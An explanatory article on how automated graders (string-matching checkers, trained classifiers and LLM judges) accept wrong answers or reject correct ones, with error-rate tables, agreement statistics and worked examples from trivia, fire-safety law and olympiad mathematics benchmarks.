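# Lenient and Strict Errors in Automated Answer-Equivalence Grading

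## Grading by answer equivalence, and its two kinds of error

Answer-equivalence grading checks whether a free-form answer to a question means the same as a reference answer, the answer (or list of answers) that a benchmark or training set stores as correct. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and returns yes or no. It is usually a program or a language model, because people are too slow and expensive for the volume of text that AI developers need to grade.

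Suppose a question asks for the probability of heads on a fair coin, the reference answer is "1/2", and the model under test writes "0.5". A teacher would mark that right, but a program that compares the two strings character by character would mark it wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, uses the same pair of numbers as its example. A grader can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong answer, such as "0.2".

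Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) formally defined answer equivalence in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. Their definition is deliberately one-sided. An answer passes if it is at least as good as the reference, and relevant extra detail does not count against it. They collected about 23,000 human ratings of answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, that did not match a reference word for word. The raters judged 55% of these answers equivalent to the reference, and a grader that required identical wording would have wrongly rejected them. How much extra or missing detail a grader should tolerate is still disputed.

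Verdicts have two main uses. In a benchmark, the evaluator averages them, so the model's score is the share of its answers that were accepted. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the trainer converts each verdict into a reward, typically 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. A grading error in a benchmark therefore misstates what the model can do, while one in training changes the model itself. The same grader often serves both purposes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one set of trivia questions, a mathematics checker for arithmetic and algebra, and a small language model answering "YES" or "NO" for several other datasets, and it uses these graders in both training and evaluation.

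### Three families of grader

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response, standardises its format, and compares it with the reference by string, numeric or symbolic rules. The simplest rule is exact match. Math-Verify, a widely used program, parses mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so it can match 1/2 with 0.5. Another common rule, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words, but Bulian and colleagues show that its scores can be badly wrong. It gives the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" 0.84 out of 1 when the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and it gives the right answer "Napoleon" 0 when the reference is "Napoleon's".

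Trained classifiers learn equivalence from examples that people have labelled. Bulian and colleagues built an early one, BEM, by training the language model BERT on their ratings. They expected this to work because comparing an answer with a known right answer is much easier than answering the question.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a question q, a reference r and a candidate answer c, then gives a verdict v. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c). An ideal judge in that scheme marks the candidate against the given reference and does not substitute its own answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose models prompted to act as judges from models fine-tuned for the job. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a fine-tuned judge built both to score benchmarks and to supply rewards.

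The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" also covers grading where the judge is given no reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain why the reference matters in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Every question has a set of correct answers, possibly a very large one. Without a reference, the judge has to decide whether a response belongs to that set, which may amount to solving the problem. With a reference, it only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to one known member of the set.

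Chandak and colleagues tested grading with and without the reference answer on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with it. They measured agreement against Math-Verify, which itself compares answers with references, so some of the advantage may come from both graders using the same method. Still, the gap is large, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also reports a benefit from the reference. In that study, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither, while guessing would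 give 0.5. Part of that benefit is mechanical, since a correct answer in that test repeats the reference.

A reference answer is less useful when many different answers would be correct. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task to draw a graph that contains a cycle. Checking a drawing for a cycle is easy, but working out whether it is the same graph as the reference graph is hard. Reference-based grading works best for short questions with one right answer.

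### Lenient and strict errors

A lenient error is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a strict error is a correct answer that it rejects. Most researchers call these false positives and false negatives, but what those names mean depends on which outcome counts as positive. Gupta and Joshi use "positive" to mean that the answer was accepted. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the answer contains a hallucination, so their false positives are strict errors. Anyone who copies false-positive rates from one paper to another without checking the definition can mistake one kind of error for the other.

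Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- lenient rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers
- strict rate = correct answers rejected / all correct answers

In medical testing terms, the lenient error rate is 1 minus specificity, and the strict error rate is 1 minus sensitivity. Estimating them requires a labelled sample, a set of answers that both people and the grader have marked.

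Two measures combine the lenient and strict rates. Balanced error is the average of the two. Youden's J, which comes from diagnostic testing, is 1 minus the lenient rate minus the strict rate, or equivalently 1 minus twice the balanced error. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts 60% of answers regardless of their content has a lenient rate of 60%, a strict rate of 40% and a J of 0. If J is below 0, the verdicts would be more informative reversed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J because it scales the measured gap between models. If two models truly differ by 10 points and the grader's J is 0.8, the measured gap will be 8 points on average. This holds when the grader has the same two rates on both models' answers, which is not guaranteed.

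In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran graders from all three families on the same trivia answers from five question-answering systems. Human annotators looked up the facts and judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. Some graders give scores between 0 and 1, so Feng and colleagues define lenient error as the average score of incorrect answers, and strict error as the average shortfall from 1 on correct answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, these averages equal the two rates defined above.

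| Grader | Family | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rule-based checker | 1.0% | 82.1% | 41.6% |
| Reference appears anywhere in the answer | Rule-based checker | 5.8% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| BEM | Trained classifier | 39.5% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| PEDANTS | Trained classifier | 31.8% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
| Five-point judge | LLM judge | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
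| Yes-or-no judge | LLM judge | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |

The rule-based checkers and the LLM judges err on the strict side here, while the classifiers err on the lenient side. Strict error falls from 82% to 28% when the rule requires an answer to contain the reference rather than match it exactly. About half of all correct answers therefore included the reference wording but were marked wrong under the exact-match rule because of the words around it.

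These figures describe a grader on a particular set of answers and do not generalize well to others. In an earlier pilot by the same team, with different models answering, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%), half the rate in the table for the same rule.

### Wrong answers accepted, and acceptances that are wrong

The lenient rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Both use the same count of wrong answers accepted, but the lenient rate divides it by all wrong answers and the other share divides it by all accepted answers, so the two can differ greatly.

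*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of wrong solutions accepted (the lenient rate) and the share of accepted solutions that were wrong for the model Qwen3-4B. The paper's graders use no reference answer, but both rates are calculated the same way for any grader. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the public unit tests accepted only 12.1% of wrong programs, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a language model that checked solutions for errors accepted 87.5% of the wrong ones, but only 46.3% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. The unit tests' lenient rate was about one-seventh of the language model's, even though a program that passed them was more likely to be wrong than a solution the language model accepted.

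The two cases differ in how often the model was right. The published figures imply that about 6% of the TACO programs were correct, against about half of the OlympiadBench solutions. Out of 1,000 TACO programs, roughly 62 are correct, and all of them pass. Of the 938 wrong ones, 12.1%, or about 113, also pass. Most of the passing programs are therefore wrong, even though the tests reject nearly nine in ten wrong programs.

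Someone deciding whether to believe a single accepted answer needs to know what share of accepted answers are wrong. That share changes with the accuracy of the model being graded, so someone choosing a grader for several models needs the lenient and strict error rates instead.

### A confusion matrix from fire-safety law

A confusion matrix compares the grader's verdicts with human verdicts, and its four cells contain enough information to compute every statistic introduced so far. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports one for questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. The questions came from a government petition portal, and the National Fire Agency's official replies served as the reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions and judged the answers. The judging prompt contained the question, the official reply and the answer, and asked for a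 1 if the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers then graded the same answers using the official replies and the relevant legal documents.

The cells below are percentages of all the answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
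| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

The judge and the human graders agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Despite this agreement, GPT-4o's accuracy is 72.0% by human grading (the column total) and 62.1% by the judge's (the row total). The judge understates the model's accuracy by 9.9 points, the difference between its strict errors (10.8%) and its lenient ones (0.9%).

The strict rate is 10.8 / 72.0 = 15.0%, so the judge rejects about one correct answer in seven. The lenient rate is 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%. These rates give a J of about 0.82 and a balanced error of about 9%. The rows show that 0.9 / 62.1 = 1.4% of the judge's acceptances are wrong, compared with 10.8 / 37.9 = 28.5% of its rejections.

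One rejected answer concerned whether any vehicle ramps open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The official reply said they might qualify for an exemption and advised the questioner to consult the local fire station. GPT-4o listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, including the relevant one. The human graders accepted this answer, but the judge rejected it. Chae and colleagues attribute this kind of error to short official replies, which led the judge to penalise more specific answers. The instruction about comprehensiveness may also have made the judge stricter, since it allows the judge to fail an answer that contains no false statement.

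The matrix gives percentages but no counts, so its smallest cell, the 3.2% lenient rate, may be based on only a few answers. The strict rate is more reliable because it is based on the larger group. It is also a little surprising, since GPT-4o was grading its own work and might have been expected to be generous.

### Why agreement and kappa hide the direction

Researchers who validate a grader often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, gives the usual formula:

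κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of acceptance. For the fire-safety judge, Po is 0.883. Chance agreement is the probability that both accept plus the probability that both reject, 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. (Chae and colleagues do report a kappa, of 0.88, but it measures agreement between the two human graders.)

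If the two error cells are exchanged, the judge alone accepts 10.8% of the answers and alone rejects 0.9%. Agreement is still 88.3%, and kappa is still 0.74 because its formula does not depend on which grader is more lenient. But the model's accuracy is now 72.0% by the judge's grades and 62.1% by the human grades, so the judge overstates it by 9.9 points instead of understating it by the same amount.

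A similar exchange occurs in practice. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using an LLM judge that marks each answer against a rubric. Rubric grading is looser than comparison with a reference, but the validation has the same form. The judge agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of verdicts, nearly the same as the fire-safety figure, and its errors were mostly lenient. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as the preferable bias for a benchmark meant to rank models. J does not support that preference, because a one-point increase in either the lenient or the strict error rate shrinks the gap between two models by the same amount.

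Valjakka and colleagues provide an even clearer example, because the judges marked the same answers. Several LLM judges marked 300 answers by Gemma-2-9B, of which a human annotator had found 186, or 62%, to be correct. Qwen2.5-7B, with a prompt that asked whether the answer was faithful to the reference, made 93 strict errors and 8 lenient ones, for a kappa of 0.376. Llama-3-8B, with a prompt that asked about factual correctness, made 16 strict errors and 64 lenient ones, for a kappa of 0.384. The kappas are nearly equal, but if the judges had been used to score a benchmark, Qwen would have put Gemma's accuracy at 34% and Llama would have put it at 78%.

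Agreement and kappa have a further weakness, which is that both depend on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose the fire-safety judge kept its two error rates and graded a much weaker model, or a much stronger one:

| Answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | Acceptances that are wrong | Rejections that are wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.2% | 0.67 | 42% | 0.8% | 0.82 |
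| 72% | 88.3% | 0.74 | 1.4% | 28.5% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 0.35 | 0.2% | 75% | 0.82 |

The grader is the same in every row. Kappa halves between the second row and the third because nearly all the answers are now correct, and two graders who accept almost everything would agree most of the time by chance. The effect can be more extreme, as in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where one judge's kappa was slightly below zero on two rare kinds of violation although its raw agreement with people was high. The bottom row also shows a problem for any benchmark that models have nearly solved, because with these error rates, three out of four rejections would be the grader's mistakes.

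Raw agreement can even favour the weaker grader. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B agrees with the labels more often (90% against 85%) because most of the responses are harmless, but judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, picking the one with the highest balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models most accurately 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for picking by plain accuracy. Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it measures whether two raters are consistent, and they see no reason to correct for chance when the true label is known. In answer grading, though, the "true" label is a human verdict, and people disagree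 too, so some of the grader errors recorded in a labelled sample will be human errors. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their two annotators, and Feng and colleagues report 0.74.

J is a better single number than agreement or kappa for choosing a grader, but like them, it does not show whether a grader leans strict or lenient. That requires stating the two error rates separately. A grader with a strict rate of 15.0% and a lenient rate of 3.2% has a J of 0.82, and so does a grader with those rates reversed. For a model that is right 72% of the time, the first grader would report an accuracy of 62% and the second 74%.

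## What an answer must match to count as correct

Every error rate depends on what the people who labelled the answers meant by "correct". They may have meant that an answer matches the reference, is true, or is what the question's author wanted to credit. For most answers, the choice makes no difference. For the rest, the same verdict can be right by one standard and a lenient or strict error by another. Researchers have not agreed on which standard to use.

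### Reference, truth and intent

The answers in Feng and colleagues' comparison of graders came from EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to trivia and web-search questions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, labelled each answer by whether it agreed with the references. They knew that some references contained factual errors but still used them as the standard. One question asks where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT's answer, that they live on the East Side of town, is true but was labelled "incorrect" because it does not match the reference.

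Feng and colleagues judged answers against the facts. Their annotators saw the question and the answer but no reference, looked up the facts, and recorded a source for each label. An answer was correct if it "answers what was asked without a material factual error". This standard avoids errors from bad references, including out-of-date ones. For example, the stored references for "What is the largest city in Ohio?" are spellings of Cleveland. Columbus has since overtaken Cleveland, so the correct answer no longer matches the references.

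Intent is harder to apply because a dataset stores the author's answer but not the thinking behind it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives an example in which the full question is "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the annotated meaning is who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model under test replied that the boy and the girl have no names, which is true and answers the more obvious reading. The LLM judge accepted this answer even though it didn't match the reference. The paper counts this as the judge's only error among 30 hand-checked answers, but concedes that the model's answer is hard to fault.

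A problem's author may also want to credit an answer that is neither true nor equal to the reference. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The task is to estimate how many integers up to 1,000,000 are "almost-square", and close estimates earn points. The exact count is 130,348, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 143,498. The problem's scoring formula is 25 − 65 × |A − C| / min(A, C), where A is the estimate and C the exact count, so GPT-5 earns 18.4 points out of 25. Omni-Judge, an LLM judge trained for this dataset, marked the answer incorrect.

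| Question | Reference | Answer | Agrees with the reference | True | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the greasers live? | Tulsa, Oklahoma | The East Side of town | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Largest city in Ohio? | Cleveland | Columbus | No | Yes | Yes, presumably |
| The cat in the hat boy and girl? | Who plays the girl in the film | The characters are unnamed | No | Yes | No |
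| How many almost-square integers? | 130,348 | 143,498 | No | No | Mostly |

Some annotation guides use both the reference answer and outside facts as standards. *CLEV* (2025) lets annotators check facts on the internet, but keeps the reference as "the primary basis for evaluation". If an annotator looks up Ohio's largest city and the result differs from the reference, they still have to decide which to follow.

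People find the reference standard easier to apply consistently. Kappa between EVOUNA's annotators ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across its ten subsets, against 0.74 for Feng and colleagues. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) also hid the references from its two annotators, who disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, for a kappa of 0.73. Most of the disputes concerned ambiguous questions ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), questions that call for a list, and questions whose answers change over time. The true gap is probably smaller, because Feng and colleagues deliberately included every answer on which their graders disagreed. On the answers they drew at random, kappa was 0.85.

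### Hard cases

Suppose the reference for a date of birth is "1879" and the answer is "14 March 1879". Most graders should accept this, since Bulian and colleagues' definition of equivalence allows relevant extra detail. Similarly, *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) orders answers by how much relevant information they contain relative to the reference. But a grader cannot check the extra detail against the reference. "15 March 1879" is equally consistent with "1879", so an answer can match the reference and still give the wrong day.

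Graders disagree more about answers that are less specific than the reference. When asked where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, one system said "Melbourne", while the references name Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted the answer, but their yes-or-no LLM judge rejected it. Chae and colleagues report that their fire-safety judge could be just as strict with underspecified answers. An answer can be true and still too vague to count as correct, as "in the southern hemisphere" would be here. Someone has to decide how precise the answer must be, and the wording of the question often does not make this clear.

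When the answer is a list, a missing item usually makes it wrong. Feng and colleagues' annotation guide applies this rule to any required part. But the reference can also be incomplete. In their pilot study, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, and the reference gave only the end. Compared with that reference, a complete answer appears to add something the question didn't ask for.

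A response may contain both the right answer and a false statement. A rule that only searches the response for the reference answer will accept it, while a rule that requires every statement to be true would reject it, even if the error is in a passing remark. Feng and colleagues' grader falls between the two. It uses an LLM to fill in a form, which a program then scores. A false statement about what the question asks, such as a wrong year for the event in question, cuts the score to a quarter. Errors in other details do not affect the score.

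The same grader gives a quarter of full credit to an answer that offers several candidates without choosing one. Strictness is reasonable here because a system could otherwise raise its score by listing every plausible answer. Such answers made up only about 2% of the sample. The human annotators were more generous than the grader and judged 69% of them correct, perhaps because some questions have more than one acceptable answer.

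A yes-or-no scheme does not cover abstentions, because "I don't know" is neither correct nor false. Wang, Cheng and colleagues recorded refusals as answers. Feng and colleagues gave them no correct-or-incorrect label, which removed 37 of the 180 answers in their pilot test. The choice of rule changes the denominators of both error rates.

Abstaining is sometimes the right response. Omni-MATH contains 61 problems that originally came with an image, and in most of them the image is missing. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" and has 23 as its reference answer. GPT-5 replied that it could not see a figure and asked for it. It replied similarly to 28 of the 61 problems, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the necessary information was missing from all 28. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, marked all 28 replies incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. These verdicts are right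 by the reference standard, but they don't measure mathematical ability, because no one could have solved the problems as written.

A response cut off before its final answer gives the grader nothing to compare. Chandak and colleagues let models reason freely but grade only the text inside the final-answer tags, so a response that runs out of tokens first should fail even if the right value appears in its working. Rejecting it is not a strict error, since the response contains no final answer. The evaluator's token limit may still have caused the failure, but an accuracy score counts it the same as a mathematical mistake.

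### Tolerance written into a prompt

Rounding and units are the hard cases that benchmark authors most often settle in advance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, publish the exact prompt for their Olympiad questions, a set of short-answer problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5 is the judge, with an instruction to grade "strictly, but fairly". It must accept:

- an equivalent algebraic expression
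- a number "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the reference, with 6.69 ≈ 6.7 as the example
- an equivalent name for a compound or formula
- an answer that is equivalent once units are taken into account

Each item is a rule against a possible strict error. The rounding rule makes it clear that rejecting 6.69 is an error, whereas without it the rejection could be defended as following the reference.

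The rounding rule is looser for small numbers than for large ones, however, because it counts decimal places and ignores the size of the number. Read literally, it accepts 0.04 when the reference is 0.01, since both round to 0.0, although one is four times the other. It rejects 1,234.7 when the reference is 1,234.5, a difference of less than 0.02%. GPT-5 may well apply the rule more sensibly, but then the real tolerance depends on GPT-5's judgment. The prompt also has no explicit rule for responses that give several candidate answers, add false claims or abstain.

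Question writers settle much of what counts as correct before grading begins. Their guidelines require a single numeric or algebraic answer, defined variables, clear sign conventions and a named unit, and they forbid problems with more than one interpretation. One sample physics problem asks for an equilibrium position in terms of a small quantity α and tells the solver to keep only the constant term and the term in α. A solver who gives a more accurate expression has not followed the instructions, and the judge does not need to guess how accurate an approximation the question writer wanted.

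Chandak and colleagues go further and filter out questions that are not specific or have more than one right answer. This brings the three standards closer together but also changes the mix of subjects in the benchmark, so the score measures a narrower set of abilities.

### Two examples from Omni-MATH-2

Ballon and colleagues reviewed all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, edited 647, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for exact-answer grading. They released the result as Omni-MATH-2. They then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers, and two mathematicians examined a sample of the cases where the judges disagreed.

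One problem takes the numbers 1 to n in any order, a₁ to aₙ, and asks for the smallest possible value of the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). The reference leaves the result as a sum:

Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

GPT-5 gave the closed form ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The two look nothing alike, so comparing their values for small n is a sensible first check.

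| n | Terms of the reference sum | Sum | n(n + 1)/3 | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 6.67 | 7 |

In general, the term 2i − 1 is the smaller one (or ties) when i is at most (n + 2)/3. Let k be that bound rounded down. The first k terms are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, ..., which add up to k². The remaining terms count down from n − k to 1 and add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. If n = 3m, then k = m and the total is 3m² + m, which equals n(n + 1)/3. If n = 3m + 2, then k = m + 1 and the total is 3m² + 5m + 2, which also equals n(n + 1)/3. If n = 3m + 1, the total is 3m² + 3m + 1, which exceeds n(n + 1)/3 by 1/3, so rounding n(n + 1)/3 up gives the total.

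GPT-5 mini accepted the closed form. Omni-Judge rejected it because it contained a ceiling function and the reference did not. This is a strict error by any standard, because the answer is true and equivalent to the reference, and an author who asked for a minimum would be unlikely to object to a simpler formula.

The other problem asks for all ordered pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9² + 2² = 85, 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, and 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), and gave a rule for generating them: if (m, n) is a solution, so is (5m − n, m). Starting from (2, 1), this rule gives (9, 2), then (43, 9), and so on indefinitely.

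The reference answer's error comes from the stored solution. It assumes a solution with the smallest possible m + n, proves that the smaller number in such a pair must be 1, and then presents the pairs containing a 1 as the complete list. Those pairs are only the starting points of infinite families, so the list omits all the later pairs. The request for the pairs "in explicit form" would also be odd if the author expected only four.

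GPT-5 mini rejected GPT-5's answer because it included pairs that were not in the reference. The prompt instructed GPT-5 mini to treat the reference as correct, so the rejection was right by the reference standard, but it was a strict error by the standard of truth. Omni-Judge accepted the answer because it contained the four reference pairs. That was a lenient error by the reference standard. The verdict was correct by the standard of truth, but only by luck, since a list padded with wrong pairs would pass the same test.

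### How often the reference and the facts disagree

Feng and colleagues sampled 998 answers from EVOUNA, about half of them marked correct in the dataset. They labelled 400 of these for factual correctness and weighted the results to represent the whole sample. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong.

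A grader that reproduced EVOUNA's labels perfectly would have no errors by the reference standard, but measured against the facts, it would have a strict rate of about 22% and a lenient rate of about 7% in this sample. Those rates depend on the sample's even split between answers marked correct and incorrect. Across the full dataset, people marked about 78% of answers correct. If the 30% and 4% label error rates also hold there, the strict rate falls to about 8% and the lenient rate rises to about 18%. The lenient rate rises because wrong answers are scarcer, so the ones accepted by mistake make up a larger share of them.

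The 30% figure is also uncertain. On the 167 answers where the graders had disagreed, the two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.50, and over all 400 answers one of them marked 113 incorrect and the other 88. Even so, the gap between 30% and 4% is too large to be explained by differences between annotators. An answer that matches a reference is usually right, but one that does not match may be a correct answer missing from the dataset's references.

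### Is an incomplete reference the grader's error?

*Judging Against the Reference* argues that a judge should follow the reference rather than its own knowledge. Facts change over time and differ between regions, and some datasets use counterfactual answers on purpose, so a judge that substitutes its own knowledge can undermine the test. Wang, Lin and colleagues adopt the same policy for their longer research questions, where the judge must follow the rubric even if it finds the rubric wrong. A practical argument for this policy is that a faulty reference will mislead every grader that follows instructions, so the remedy is to correct the dataset rather than replace the grader.

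Feng and colleagues take the opposing view and count a correct answer marked wrong as the grader's error, even when the reference is at fault. Their reason is that people who read a benchmark score want to know how often the model was right, and every correct answer marked wrong lowers that score. In their development data, a yes-or-no judge working from the references made 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones on 624 answers, and most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. Leaving those out would make the judge look far more accurate than its verdicts are. It may also favour weaker models, since a strong model is more likely to find a solution that whoever wrote the reference missed, as GPT-5 did with the pairs.

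Both arguments are sound, since it makes sense to set faulty references aside when choosing between graders but they have to count when judging how far a score can be trusted. The safest course is to report them separately, as Ballon and colleagues do for the 100 disagreements they examined. They found 11 wrong or incomplete references and 3 badly posed problems, and excluded all 14 when calculating how often each judge was at fault. The exclusion hardly matters for Omni-Judge, which gave about 86 wrong verdicts, only 5 of them because of dataset errors. It matters much more for GPT-5 mini, because dataset errors caused 9 of its roughly 12 wrong verdicts and excluding them leaves only about 3.

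## Why rule-based checkers reject correct answers

A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer even when the reference is right and complete, because it recognises only the equivalences its programmers wrote rules for. Wrong answers seldom match a reference by accident, so most of these checkers' errors are strict.

### Exact match in question answering

Exact match came from reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD to open-domain question answering, where a system answers factual questions without being given a passage. In reading-comprehension tests, the answer is a phrase in the passage, so a system that copies it will usually match the reference. The checker lowercases the answer and the references, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts the answer if it is then identical to any reference.

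Exact match fails badly when systems answer in sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* compared exact match with human judgment for 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular benchmark. Four of the systems appear below. DPR and EMDR² look up passages in Wikipedia, while InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, answers from memory.

| System | Accuracy by exact match | Accuracy by human judgment | Correct answers rejected |
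|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |

The last column follows from the other two because the annotators added correct answers to the reference lists and left the original references in place. For the same reason, the comparison could not reveal any lenient errors. Exact match ranked EMDR² first and InstructGPT with examples eleventh, but human judgment ranked that version of InstructGPT first of the twelve. The examples had shown it how short an answer should be, which probably explains why exact match rejected fewer of its correct answers than it did for InstructGPT without examples.

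Across all the systems, exact match rejected 493 distinct correct answers. About half meant the same as a reference in different words, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". A tenth contained the reference inside an explanation. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference. Normalisation can even cause a mismatch. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not match "s block".

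An older method stores each reference answer as a regular expression, a pattern that can match several wordings. On 444 questions from a 2002 question-answering contest, scoring with these patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human grading did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. It still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, because the patterns missed correct answers whose wording their writers had not foreseen.

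### Three steps in a mathematics checker

Mathematical answers are easier to check than trivia answers in one respect, because software can calculate whether two expressions are equal. But the checker first has to find the answer in the response and convert it into a form the software can read. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists correct answers that an earlier checker missed at each step. The company had used that checker to rank models on 1,324 hard problems from MATH.

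A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer because it fails to find it. Models had to end with "Final answer is", the answer itself, and "I hope it is correct". The checker therefore found no answer in a response that ended "So it's 1/9". It also missed answers marked with the box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas, although many models mark final results this way. These rejections are strict errors if the benchmark is meant to measure only mathematics, but not if it also measures instruction following, since the prompt showed the required ending in five worked examples. A checker that reads only the last box can fail too, because it misses half the answer when a model boxes two solutions separately.

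The checker next strips formatting and converts the text into a number or an algebraic expression. The old leaderboard code could not parse "100%", a matrix, or a union of two intervals, and it parsed the plane equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. Units can cause errors whether the checker keeps or deletes them. A checker that keeps them may reject 18.8 when the reference is 18.8°, and one that deletes them will compare 3 with 180 when the reference is "3 hours" and the answer is "180 minutes".

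Most checkers compare two answers by running the fastest tests first. They check whether the strings are identical, then whether the numbers are equal or close, and then whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero. The old leaderboard code rejected 0.333333 for 1/3 and "k = 1" for 1. Algebra software can also be slow, and a checker that stops after a few seconds without a result may record a mismatch.

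Some equivalences depend on the question as well as the two answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem that asks for an angle, where the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a checker that drops the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45 and finds them unequal. In another example from the paper, the reference uses the symbol for choosing 4 things from n, and the model wrote out the formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A program can easily verify that the two are equal, but only if its author programmed it to interpret that symbol.

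### How many correct answers the rules lose

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of three checkers commonly used in reinforcement learning. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, and GPT-4o labelled whether each one matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a general-science set, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa 0.93). The figures below are for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model they sampled.

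| Checker | Strict rate, mathematics (average) | Range over the four sets | Strict rate, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mostly string matching | 14% | 8–22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 8% | 5–14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 7% | 5–12% | 53% |

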